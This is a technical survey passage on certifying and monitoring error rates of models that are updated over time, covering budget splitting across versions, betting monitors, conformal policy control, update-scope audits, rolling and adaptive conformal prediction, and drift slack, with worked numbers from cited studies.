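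The constant makes the shares add up to δ. If it were 2, they would add up to 1.69δ, and the operator would exceed δ without noticing. This schedule allots about 1.6 times as much as the quadratic one to the 52nd version, and about ten times as much to the 1,000th.

### Choose first, calibrate afterwards

A split budget is only one part of a valid procedure. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, build a full protocol for a question-answering service in which a language model draws on retrieved documents and returns a set of answers. A miss is a set that lacks the right answer. The documents sit at several sites that share only compressed scores, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on this. The operator may change the model, the documents, the scoring rule or the threshold as often as necessary, under four conditions:

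1. Choose the next version first, then draw fresh labelled questions and calibrate that version on them.
2. Charge every calibration attempt to one budget, δ_cal, including attempts whose version never goes into service.
3. Fix the threshold, the promised limit and the monitor's bet before each question arrives.
4. Keep one record of evidence running across all versions, and never reset it.

In one simulation by Dubey and Huo, an operator broke these rules by calibrating 100 equally good candidates at a target of 10%, picking the one with the lowest threshold, and keeping that threshold. The chosen candidate's miss rate averaged 15.9%, compared with 9.9% when the operator recalibrated it on a fresh set drawn after the choice. The operator can compare any number of candidates on old data without using any of the budget, as long as the fresh data play no part in the choice. The operator can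 also choose after seeing the fresh data, but then has to list the candidates beforehand and divide that attempt's share of the budget among them.

Discarded attempts count because an operator could otherwise redraw calibration sets until one gave a favorable limit. The timing rule matters as much. When a simulated operator broke it by setting the limit after seeing whether the answer was a miss, the monitor raised a false alarm in 15% of runs, three times the allowed rate.

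### A limit above the target

With 100 calibration questions and a target miss rate of 10%, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score. This keeps the miss rate at or below 10% only on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set might give a true miss rate of 13% for as long as the version is in service. A monitor testing whether the miss rate exceeds 10% would then eventually raise an alarm, even though the operator had done everything correctly.

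Dubey and Huo therefore give each version its own limit, which they call an allowance. The calculation is exact. If the scores are continuous, the share of future right answers that score above a randomly drawn calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The 91st smallest of 100 scores is the tenth largest, so the true miss rate behaves like the tenth smallest of 100 uniform random numbers. This is a Beta(10, 91) distribution, with a mean of 9.9%. In general, for the k-th smallest of n scores and a permitted failure probability γ,

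allowance = the (1 − γ) quantile of Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

With n = 100, k = 91 and γ = 0.0125, the allowance is 0.175. The certificate therefore bounds the miss rate at 17.5%, with 98.75% probability, for a threshold chosen to target 10%. Ties between scores can only make this bound more conservative.

An operator whose contract requires a 10% limit has to choose a stricter rule. With 100 questions and the same γ, the threshold must be the 97th smallest score instead of the 91st. The average miss rate then falls to about 4%, and users get larger answer sets.

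### One monitor for all versions

Once a version is in service, a betting monitor of the kind described earlier checks it against its allowance. The wealth changes after each question by the factor

1 + λ_t (X_t − b_t),

where λ_t is the stake, X_t is 1 for a miss and b_t is the allowance of the version that answered. When a new version arrives, b_t changes but the wealth carries over. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ_e, where δ_e is the budget for false alarms. Dubey and Huo prove that

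P( wealth ever reaches 1/δ_e ) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal

if every correctly certified version stays within its allowance while in service. With 0.025 for each budget, the alarm threshold is 40 and the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The number of versions doesn't appear in the bound, and the operator may base each replacement on everything observed so far, including the wealth itself.

The proof uses a second gambler who places the same bets but loses everything as soon as a version with a wrong certificate goes into service. Until then, every version's true miss rate is at most its allowance, so the expected factor in each round is at most 1. Losing everything only lowers the wealth, so the second gambler's wealth is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a δ_e chance of ever reaching 1/δ_e. The two gamblers' wealth differs only if some certificate is wrong. The certificates'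 failure probabilities add up to at most δ_cal, so the chance that any of them is wrong is also at most δ_cal, whether or not they are independent. Adding δ_e and δ_cal gives the bound.

The same addition allows each version to be certified before use. With probability at least 1 − δ_cal, all the certificates the operator ever issues are simultaneously correct, so every version enters service with a true miss rate within its allowance. The monitor adds protection after release, but the absence of an alarm does not prove that every version is still within its allowance. An alarm means that at least one version has exceeded its allowance, but it does not identify which.

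In a simulation with 100 replacements and a total budget of 10%, an alarm or a wrong certificate occurred in 4.9% of runs. When each certificate was given a full 5%, this happened in 99.2% of runs. An operator can start a new monitor after each replacement by splitting δ_e as well, but each new monitor starts without the evidence gathered so far.

### What the experiments tested

Dubey and Huo tried the monitor on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. After 500 questions from mixed subjects, each shifted run switched to a single subject. The switch counted as harmful if a separate audit found that it had pushed the miss rate above the allowance. Within 5,000 questions, the monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful switch. It raised none in 192 runs with a harmless switch and 30 runs with no switch.

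This perfect separation is less impressive because the 210 runs are far from independent. They come from 35 combinations of subject and data split, each with a fixed pool of 30 questions. Some of the shifts were also very large, with an average miss rate of 48% on philosophy questions. In a separate simulation with an allowance of 15.5%, the monitor detected an excess of two percentage points within 6,000 questions in only 31% of runs. It detected an excess of four points in almost every run, but typically after about 3,000 questions. The answer sets were also uninformative, containing an average of 8.6 of the ten options when the subjects did not change.

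The model stayed the same in all of those runs. Dubey and Huo also tested replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter model with its 0.5-billion-parameter sibling, using 100 calibration questions and a target miss rate of 10%. When they calibrated the smaller model on fresh questions, the miss rate was 8.9% both before and after the swap. When they used the old model's scores on those same questions instead, the threshold averaged 4.92 rather than 5.58, and the miss rate rose to 15.4%. They give no confidence interval for this difference. With GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, an older and more closely matched pair, the same mistake raised the miss rate only from 13.1% to 13.7%.

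The monitor didn't catch the mistake in the Qwen swap in any of the 200 runs, because the 15.4% miss rate was above the target but below the 17.5% allowance. With a small calibration set, a miss rate about 1.5 times the target can go undetected, so the operator has to follow the first rule without relying on the alarm. When the subject changed in a harmful way, the monitor raised an alarm in more than 90% of runs, even with a correctly calibrated replacement partway through.

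### The price in labels

The next table gives the allowance for a 10% target when the operator splits a δ_cal of 0.025 equally. The last row corresponds to a year of releases at Cursor's pace.

| Versions | 100 labels each | 1,000 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.122 |
| 52 | 0.221 | 0.134 |
| 1,750 | 0.262 | 0.144 |

With 1,000 labels per version, splitting the budget among 1,750 versions instead of two raises the allowance by only about two percentage points. Labelling is the larger burden, since weekly releases would require 52,000 labels a year and Cursor's pace would require 1.75 million. The monitor needs labels too, but the operator may decide in advance to leave some questions unlabelled. The bet on those questions is then zero, and detection takes longer. For one fixed version, labels may also arrive late if the delay is unrelated to whether the answer was right.

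A model that trains after every answer becomes a new version each time, so no operator could calibrate every version. The protocol suits systems that learn in the background and release a frozen checkpoint at intervals.

It also assumes that, while a version is in service, the scores of right answers follow the same distribution as in that version's calibration set. The questions can change from one version to the next, because each version has its own calibration set. But if the questions become harder a day after release, the certificate no longer applies, and only the monitor can detect the problem, after enough misses.

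### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Another approach certifies a new version on answers that earlier versions gave, which saves most of the fresh labels. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a model by its policy, the probability it gives to each possible answer to a question. They start from a policy whose risk is known to be at most α, and they limit how much more often the new policy may give an answer than the safe one did. The capped policy is

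π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x) ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β leaves the new policy unchanged. Suppose there are three possible answers to a type of question, and only C is wrong:

| Answer | Safe policy | New policy | Capped, β = 2 | Capped, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
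| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| C (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The operator doesn't know that C is wrong, but has 1,000 checked answers from the safe policy, about 50 of them C. With β = 0.95, the capped policy gives answer C 1.96 times as often as the safe policy did, so each of the 50 errors counts as 1.96 errors, for an estimated risk of 9.8%. The method then adds an imaginary error for the next question and gives it the largest possible weight, which brings the estimate to just under 10%. At β = 0.96, the estimate would be just over 10%. The method raises β from its lowest value in small steps and stops before the estimate exceeds α, so it would stop at about 0.95.

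The system does not need retraining. It can draw an answer from one of the two policies and accept or reject it at random with the right probability, repeating until it accepts one. A lower tolerance therefore takes more computing time when the model answers.

The promise is an average, and it applies to each round separately:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The term ε measures stability, roughly the expected relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. If that change is 1%, with α = 0.10 and B = 1, the bound is 0.109. An unlucky set of past data can still lead to a policy with a higher risk, as with ordinary conformal risk control.

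The operator must know a policy that is safe at level α and be able to compute the probability that each policy gives to each answer. The distribution of questions must stay the same, so that only the policy changes. The proof also requires exact weights. After several rounds, the past data come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier answers, and exact weights require a sum over all possible orderings of the data. This is infeasible for more than a few rounds, so Prinster and colleagues treat the past policies as one mixture. The proof doesn't cover this approximation.

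In their largest test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed improvements to sequences in a synthetic benchmark modelled on protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept the share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Those limits are much looser than a contract that allows 5% errors. In three regression tasks, where the model chose which data to collect next, the method kept violations near a limit of 20%.

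### A high probability in each round

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guarantee that holds on average with one that holds with high probability. In each round, the method takes a finite list of variants of the updated model, such as the same model at different temperatures, and estimates each variant's risk from reweighted past data. It replaces the sum over orderings with an approximation that a standard algorithm computes quickly.

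To allow for selection bias, the method uses a margin meant to cover the largest underestimate of any listed variant's risk. It multiplies each past example's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each variant separately, and records the largest sum. It repeats this many times to estimate how large the worst underestimate is likely to be, and takes the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded sums as the margin. A variant qualifies if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If none qualifies, the operator uses a fallback policy known to be safe.

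Guo and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many rounds, the probability that the current risk exceeds α is at most δ. This bound applies to each round separately and isn't guaranteed after any finite number of rounds. With δ = 0.1, about five of 52 weekly versions could exceed α without contradicting the result. Splitting δ across the rounds would not fix this, because the proof holds δ fixed and doesn't show that the margin stays accurate as the failure probability shrinks. The proof also assumes that questions are drawn independently from one distribution, that every policy gives every action a positive probability, and that the sequence of past policies stabilises.

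In experiments on breast cancer diagnosis and stock selection, with 500 runs each, the method had lower risk than the alternatives and stayed within the limit as often as intended. In the language-model experiment, it controlled the selective risk on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. But the model versions were a fixed series of fine-tuned checkpoints, so the answers could not influence the training. The experiment therefore tests whether the method handles large changes between versions, but not whether it handles the feedback that makes online learning difficult.

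Another test involved filtering false claims out of medical answers from a model that did not change. The non-monotonic method from Prinster and colleagues kept the average error rate on target, but the error rate exceeded the target in too many of the 1,000 random splits. The high-probability method, which has the stronger guarantee, met its target across splits. It also kept more true claims than Learn then Test, whose guarantee holds for finite samples when the data are independent.

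### Certifying where an update acts

For some updates, the operator mainly wants assurance that nothing changed beyond what was intended. The EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration both allow for changes that a developer has specified in advance, and *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to test whether an update changed anything else. Before training, the developer declares a scope, such as medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration so that nobody can change it later without being detected. After training, the operator runs both versions on ordinary questions outside the scope and measures the share of decisions that differ, called the leakage. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the audit can use unlabelled traffic.

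The test bets against the hypothesis that the leakage is at least 2%. With the largest stake, 149 unchanged decisions in a row would certify the update at the 5% level, but a single changed decision would reduce the evidence to zero. The test therefore divides its stake among ten assumed leakage rates from 0 to 1.8%. It then needs 172 questions to certify an update that changes nothing outside the update's scope. A confidence sequence, which certifies every tolerance at once, needs 451. If the true leakage is 1%, the test typically needs 1,070 questions and the confidence sequence 2,340.

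A simulation by Usama and Qadir shows why an ordinary test is inadequate. They simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, so any certificate of leakage below 2% would be wrong, and rechecked the evidence every five questions. A standard exact binomial bound at the 5% level falsely certified 33% of these updates, compared with 3.3% for the one-sided test and 0.05% for the confidence sequence.

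With high probability, the guarantee holds at every look. It can also cover a whole series of updates if the operator allots update t an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) and audits each update on fresh traffic. The rate at which the first and latest versions make different decisions outside all the declared scopes is then at most the sum of the individual limits. At 2% per update, that sum reaches 100% after 50 updates, so the bound would become uninformative within a year for a model with weekly releases. Reusing one audit set to decide which updates to accept would require a correction for every possible history of decisions, the same branching that Feng and colleagues tried to control.

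Leakage measures change rather than error, but together with the old version's error rate it bounds the new version's error outside the scope. There, the new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the decision changed. If the old version errs on 5% of these questions and the leakage is at most 2%, the new version errs on at most 7%. Inside the scope, where the update is supposed to change answers, the operator still needs labels. For a gate that releases answer sets, the operator would have to count every change in the released set as a changed decision.

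Most ordinary updates would fail the test. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with LoRA, which changed 22% of its decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of those on other subjects. On the other subjects, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by about one point. Running the unchanged model with different batch sizes altered 0.7% of decisions, so no certificate can guarantee a lower rate of change than that.

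Certificates became possible when training also penalised departures from the old version's decisions on unlabelled questions in the same format. For most LoRA updates, this penalty reduced leakage to between a third and a seventh of its original level. Updates trained with it received certificates at a 5% tolerance after a few hundred to a few thousand questions, although one of two models lost part of a small medical improvement. The approach works for multiple-choice and similar decisions. In open-ended chat, changing only the batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update received a certificate.

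### Agents that edit themselves

Some agents propose changes to themselves, so the system under test also decides what to test. Sengupta's design limits what such an agent can change. The base model stays frozen, and the agent may alter only a small component that chooses among written strategy instructions, plus the prompts, tools and step limits around the model. A gate runs the current and the edited agent on the same tasks and accepts an edit to this surrounding software if

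lower confidence bound on the gain − s · W ≥ −tolerance.

Here W is the distance between the two reward distributions, and s describes how strongly an edit changes the data later used to judge the agent. The confidence level comes from the slowly shrinking budget described at the start of this section.

The gate is meant to ensure, with high probability, that no accepted edit makes the agent worse by more than the tolerance, however many edits are accepted. Sengupta calls this guarantee an open conjecture. The proofs for the individual statistical tools assume that the data and the proposed edits come from outside the system. The operator would also have to know s, and no available method can estimate it during operation with a guarantee on the estimate. And since the gate compares each edit with the current agent, small losses can add up, as they do in bio-creep. With a tolerance of one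 percentage point, 20 accepted edits could together make the agent 20 points worse.

This gate has had little testing. On 52 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it accepted no edits. The full system ran without it because one round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other controllers together. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the full system solved 34 tasks, five more than a control run with all the algorithms switched off. But the run with only the gate solved 36, and it was equivalent to the control because the gate had accepted no edits. Two runs of the same configuration thus differed by seven tasks, more than the five-task gain attributed to the full system.

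## Can the threshold be recalibrated from the stream that trains the model?

If someone scores every answer before the model trains on it, the stream supplies calibration examples that the answering version had never seen. But each score comes from a different version, so an operator who took the 90% quantile of all the logged scores would be comparing the current model with earlier versions. Rolling conformal prediction solves this by comparing scores only within a single version. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't change the scores and instead corrects the threshold after each error.

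### Comparing answers under the model of their time

Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, use each labelled question twice, first to calibrate the current version and then to train the next one. Let s_i be the scoring rule of the version that answered question i, which may depend in any way on the questions before i. After n questions, a candidate answer y to a new question x enters the released set if

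(number of i ≤ n with s_i(x, y) > s_i(x_i, y_i)) < (1 − α)(n + 1),

where y_i is the right answer to question i. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10 the right-hand side is 900.9. The method therefore releases every candidate that scores above the old right answer in at most 900 of the 1,000 comparisons. For a frozen model this is exactly split conformal prediction.

Both scores in a comparison come from the same version of the model, so an update that multiplies all scores by 1.5 doesn't change the result, though it would invalidate a fixed threshold.

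The method needs fewer labels but more computing time. To answer question 1,001, the operator has to score each candidate under every past version of the model, and so has to keep all those versions. This is impractical for a large model that changes after every answer. It is much easier for the hospital assistant with weekly LoRA updates, because all questions within a week share a version and a year's history is only 52 adapters.

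### Where the factor of two comes from

Cheng and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable data, the released set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − 2α, no matter how the developer trains the model. The guarantee at α = 0.10 is therefore 80%, and an operator who needs 90% has to set α to 0.05.

The proof is short if the questions are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie. Version i is fixed before question i arrives, so question i and the new question are both fresh draws for it. Let p_i be the probability, given question i, that the right answer to the new question scores higher under version i than the right answer to question i. By the usual ranking argument, p_i is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any version. The values p₁, …, p₁₀₀₀ therefore behave like 1,000 independent uniform random numbers.

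The set misses the new right answer if that answer scores higher in at least 901 comparisons, which leaves at most 99 in which it scores lower. Now take the 199 comparisons with the smallest p_i. At most 99 of them can be among those where the new answer scored lower, so it must have scored higher in at least 100. But these are the comparisons in which a higher score was least likely. The j-th smallest of 1,000 uniform numbers is j/1,001 on average, so the expected number of higher scores among the 199 is

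(1 + 2 + … + 199) / 1,001 ≈ 19.9.

Markov's inequality bounds the probability of 100 or more at 19.9/100, just under 2α. For exchangeable data that are not independent, Cheng and colleagues use a different argument, related to the fact that doubling an average of valid p-values makes it valid.

The factor cannot be improved without further assumptions. Cheng and colleagues construct an example in which the ranking of the hardest answers never stops changing from one version to the next. Each right answer has a difficulty z, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Odd-numbered versions use z as the score, while even-numbered versions reverse the order of the hardest 18% by giving an answer with z above 0.82 the score 1.82 − z. Each version, if properly calibrated on its own, would miss 10% of right answers.

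An answer with z = 0.95 scores higher than 95% of past answers under the odd versions and 87% under the even ones, an average of 91%. Every answer with z above 0.82 has the same average, so in the long run the method excludes them all and misses 18%. A different choice of reversed range can bring coverage arbitrarily close to 80% or push it above 90%. If the versions eventually settle on one ranking, coverage returns towards 1 − α, and the remaining loss of coverage depends on how stable the scores are.

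### Coverage in the experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a linear regression with 200 coefficients, refitted after each example in streams of 40,000. Average coverage over 100 streams was almost exactly the nominal 1 − α, even though such a model becomes erratic when the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients. In a related test with 5,000 examples, rolling conformal prediction produced clearly narrower intervals than split conformal prediction at similar coverage, because it could train on all the data.

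The second experiment trained a five-class classifier by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model a little after each example. Coverage was again close to the nominal level with two scores and three schedules for reducing the step size.

For the third, a small neural network was trained once on each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Coverage on 1,000 test images was reasonable throughout. This was a single training run, so it doesn't show how much coverage varies between runs.

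All three streams had a constant distribution, and all three training procedures tended to stabilize. Cheng and colleagues describe how to apply the method to a language model under continual fine-tuning, but they do not test it in that setting. The abrupt task changes that Shihab and colleagues used would be a harder test, and would also break exchangeability because the questions themselves changed.

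### A loose bound on the current risk

The 1 − 2α guarantee is an average over possible streams at one fixed time. For independent data from one distribution, Cheng and colleagues also bound the current risk at all times at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n,

current risk ≤ 2α + √( 2 · ln((n+1)²/δ) / (α²(n+1)) ).

An operator would like to have exactly this kind of bound, but the numbers are disappointing. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 they are:

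| Examples so far | Bound on the current risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 100% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 28% |

The bound drops below 100% only after about 6,400 examples, and it never falls below 20%. To certify 10%, it would need about 49 million examples, even with the best choice of α, 0.025.

Part of the looseness comes from crudely dividing δ among all values of n, as described earlier. More of it comes from the α² in the denominator, which multiplies the second term by ten when α = 0.10. The experiments suggest that the true risk is much lower, but the bound cannot certify this.

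### Correcting the threshold after each error

Rolling conformal prediction allows any change in the model but none in the distribution of questions. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, allows both. It sets the threshold at the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores, where α_t is a working level that can differ from the nominal level α. After each answer it updates

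α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. With α = 0.10, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which enlarges the sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the level stays put on average when one answer in ten is a miss.

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

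α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors),

and rearranging gives

running error − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The working level cannot move far. If it drops below 0, the method releases every possible answer, so the next round cannot be a miss and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the method releases nothing, so the next round is a certain miss and the level falls. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

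|running error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The argument uses no probability and holds for every sequence of questions and models, at every T. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the update depends only on the record of hits and misses. A developer can therefore change how the sets are built, as long as they still grow and shrink with the working level.

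With α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the bound equals 181/T, so it guarantees a running error within one percentage point of 10% only after 18,100 answers. But most of this allowance is for too few errors. The running error can exceed α only if the working level has fallen below its starting value, and it can fall by at most 0.105. The excess is therefore at most 21/T, which is 2.1 points after 1,000 answers and one point after 2,100, although the first 23 answers could still all be errors.

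### Repairing a stale threshold

In the earlier example with exponential scores, an update raised the error rate at the old threshold from 10% to 21.5%. If the operator keeps the old calibration scores, adaptive conformal inference lowers the working level from 0.10 to about 0.032, which raises the threshold to 3.45, where the new model errs 10% of the time. By the equation for the running error, this drop takes 0.068/0.005, or about 14, more errors than the nominal rate allows. The correction is largely complete after a few hundred answers, and it works even if nobody knows that the model was updated.

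Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting the daily volatility of share prices with a standard financial model, which they refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed level of 0.10, coverage over two-year periods sometimes strayed far from 90%, for instance for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. They show results for four stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

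The long-run bound allows bad stretches. Opoku and Banahene note that the same sum applies to any window, so the error rate over K consecutive answers is α + D/(γK), where D is the fall in the working level during the window. With γ = 0.005, the error rate over 1,000 answers could reach 30% if the working level started near its maximum. A long run of easy questions raises the working level, so a bad update that follows a good period arrives when the threshold is already low and the sets are small.

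### Meeting the target without a model

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure that meets the long-run target without looking at the questions. In its simplest form at α = 0.10, it releases the set of all possible answers for nine questions and an empty set for the tenth, then repeats. The running error is exactly 10% after every tenth question and never higher. But the current risk is always 0 or 1, and users learn nothing from the sets.

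The long-run bound allows this, and the proof for adaptive conformal inference even relies on these two extreme sets. A better score function therefore doesn't help meet the target, although it makes the sets smaller and more useful.

The bound is also weak for a gate that releases or withholds a single answer. If withholding counts as no error, the running error still stays within the bound of α + 21/T, because a gate that withholds everything makes no errors. But a gate could also satisfy the bound by releasing one answer in ten and getting every released answer wrong. The selective risk would then be 100%, so adaptive conformal inference in this form cannot meet the hospital's contract.

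### What weighting past prompts adds

Since the long-run rate cannot distinguish a good method from a useless one, Opoku and Banahene compared methods by how they perform soon after the prompts change. Their method, PromptShift-CRC, uses the adaptive update and gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. When the current prompt is unlike past ones, the method relies on the most recent prompts instead. The model stays frozen, so the experiments test only drift in the prompts.

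They first used five kinds of synthetic stream, each with three major changes, and ran each kind 30 times. The target error rate was 10%:

| Method | Errors overall | Errors in the 150 rounds after a change | Errors in the worst 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold throughout | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Recent scores, no adaptive update | 14.6% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the adaptive update | 12.1% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
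| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Adaptive update with a short window | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

The adaptive update accounts for most of the improvement, and weighting by similarity adds almost nothing. Even the best method in the table had an error rate well above the target over some stretches of 120 rounds.

DtACI, the method in the last row, comes from a later paper by the same two statisticians, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). It runs the adaptive update with many step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well. The paper bounds the method's short-term performance without the 2021 analysis's assumption that nobody refits the model.

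The results on real model outputs were similar. Opoku and Banahene had GPT-2 continue 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, grouped into blocks by toxicity. They counted an error when a continuation's toxicity score was above the threshold. In the first 150 rounds after a change of block, the error rate was 14.4% with the original threshold, 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC and 10.0% with the adaptive update and a short window. A long window did slightly better, at 9.3%.

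Weighting made little difference here because prompts on similar topics can carry different risks. When the current prompt came from the most toxic group, past prompts from that group received only 1.03 times as much weight as the others. A sharper weighting picked out similar prompts but brought no consistent gain. The best window was short on the synthetic streams and long on the toxicity data, so the practical advantage of PromptShift-CRC is that it avoids the worst choice.

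On MMLU the methods met the target error rate in a way that resembles the alternating sets. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, but it often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the thresholds had to be close to their maximum in every subject area. Under the study's intervention rule, every method would have stepped in on at least 99.9% of questions, almost never letting the model answer.

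### Stronger promises about the current risk

A better measure adds up how far the current risk is from the nominal level in each round. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, call this the training-conditional regret:

regret = Σ_t E| current risk in round t − α |.

In the scheme with nine full sets and one empty one, the gap is 0.10 in nine rounds and 0.90 in the tenth, an average of 0.18 per round. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T even though the running error meets the target. Conversely, a method whose regret grows more slowly than T must also meet the long-run target.

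The first method, DriftOCP, divides the stream into blocks, each three times as long as the last, and sets each block's threshold from the scores in the previous block. If the number of misses within a block differs too much from the expected number, the method starts again with a short block, which still uses the old threshold. It checks every possible starting point within the current block, because too many misses in one stretch and too few in another could cancel out. If the score distribution changes abruptly N times, the regret grows like √((N+1)T), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method based on such thresholds can do better in the worst case. Ignoring those factors and any constants, three changes in 10,000 rounds would give an average gap of two percentage points.

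For a block that begins around round 1,000, however, the proof sets the alarm limit so high that it would take about 5,900 misses in a row to reach it. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues used a lower limit, which 20 misses in a row would exceed. With that limit, DriftOCP performed about as well as adaptive conformal inference did with the best step size for each stream, which an operator could not have known in advance.

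DriftOCP requires scores from a model trained on separate data. For a model that learns from the stream itself, Liang and colleagues offer DriftOCP-full, which refits the model for every candidate answer and works only under stronger conditions. The data must be independent over time, which excludes users who react to the model's earlier answers. Training must also be stable, meaning that replacing one of m training examples changes any prediction by at most L/m for some constant L. Liang and colleagues verify this condition for several classical procedures, including some forms of SGD, but not for fine-tuning neural networks.

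In simulations with a linear model that kept learning through abrupt changes, this approach gave narrower intervals and steadier coverage than a pretrained model did. But the regret bound applies to a sum of expected gaps, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether today's version has a large gap.

### The cost of a strict running error

A tight limit on the running error can make the current risk worse. Over 10,000 answers, the number of errors from a perfectly calibrated predictor with a 10% risk varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference never allows more than 21 errors above the expected number, so it has to release larger sets than necessary after a run of bad luck, and it releases sets that are too small after good luck.

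*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when a long-run coverage guarantee must increase regret on stable data. Suppose a method is guaranteed to keep the running error within a constant times T^(−β) of α on every possible stream. If β is at most 1/2, the method can still match the regret of split conformal prediction, which grows like √T on stable data. If β is larger, the regret must grow like T^β in the worst case.

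Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, so its current risk never settles. For a well-calibrated frozen model and a step size of γ = 0.005, the current risk fluctuates around 10% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.05 would tighten the long-run bound from 181/T to 19/T, but increase the standard deviation to almost five points.

Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by running split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the running error is about to leave the permitted range. With β = 1/2, this range shrinks at the same rate as chance variation. Their method uses a fixed scoring rule. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) observes that research on online conformal prediction under drift has concentrated on updating the threshold and mostly takes the model as given.

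## How much slack does drift cost?

The slack in a bound depends on the quantity it limits. To compare the running error with the average risk so far, an operator only has to allow for chance, however much the model changes. With the formula of Howard and colleagues, that allowance is 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 answers. To bound the risk of the version in use now, the operator must also limit how far that version can differ from the ones that produced the record. The allowance for this difference is the drift slack.

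A simple case shows how the two allowances compete. Suppose the current risk can rise by at most r from one answer to the next. At any one fixed time, with probability at least 1 − δ,

current risk ≤ error rate over the last n answers + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + r · (n + 1)/2.

The last term is the drift slack. It grows with n because a longer window reaches back to older versions. For δ = 0.05 and r = 0.0001, or one percentage point per 100 answers, the terms are:

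| Window (answers) | Sampling term | Drift term | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.005 | 0.127 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.500 | 0.512 |

The best window has about 530 answers, and even then the total slack is 8 points. If the model drifted ten times more slowly, the best window would have about 2,500 answers and the slack would be 3.7 points, because the slack shrinks only with the cube root of the drift rate r. In practice the operator doesn't know r, and the published bounds differ mainly in what they use in its place.

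### Old scores from a different distribution

One substitute is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Opoku and Banahene use it in a bound for weighted calibration, which they derive from a theorem that Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published in 2023. If the method gives past score s a weight p_s, with weights that add up to 1, then

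probability of an error now ≤ α + 2 · Σ p_s · TV(L_s, L_now),

where L_s is the distribution that score s came from and L_now is the distribution of the next score. The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps an old score with the new one, which changes the data in two places. For a loss between 0 and B instead of a plain error, the same argument multiplies the penalty by B, since an expected loss can change by at most B times the total variation distance. This extends the bound to risk control.

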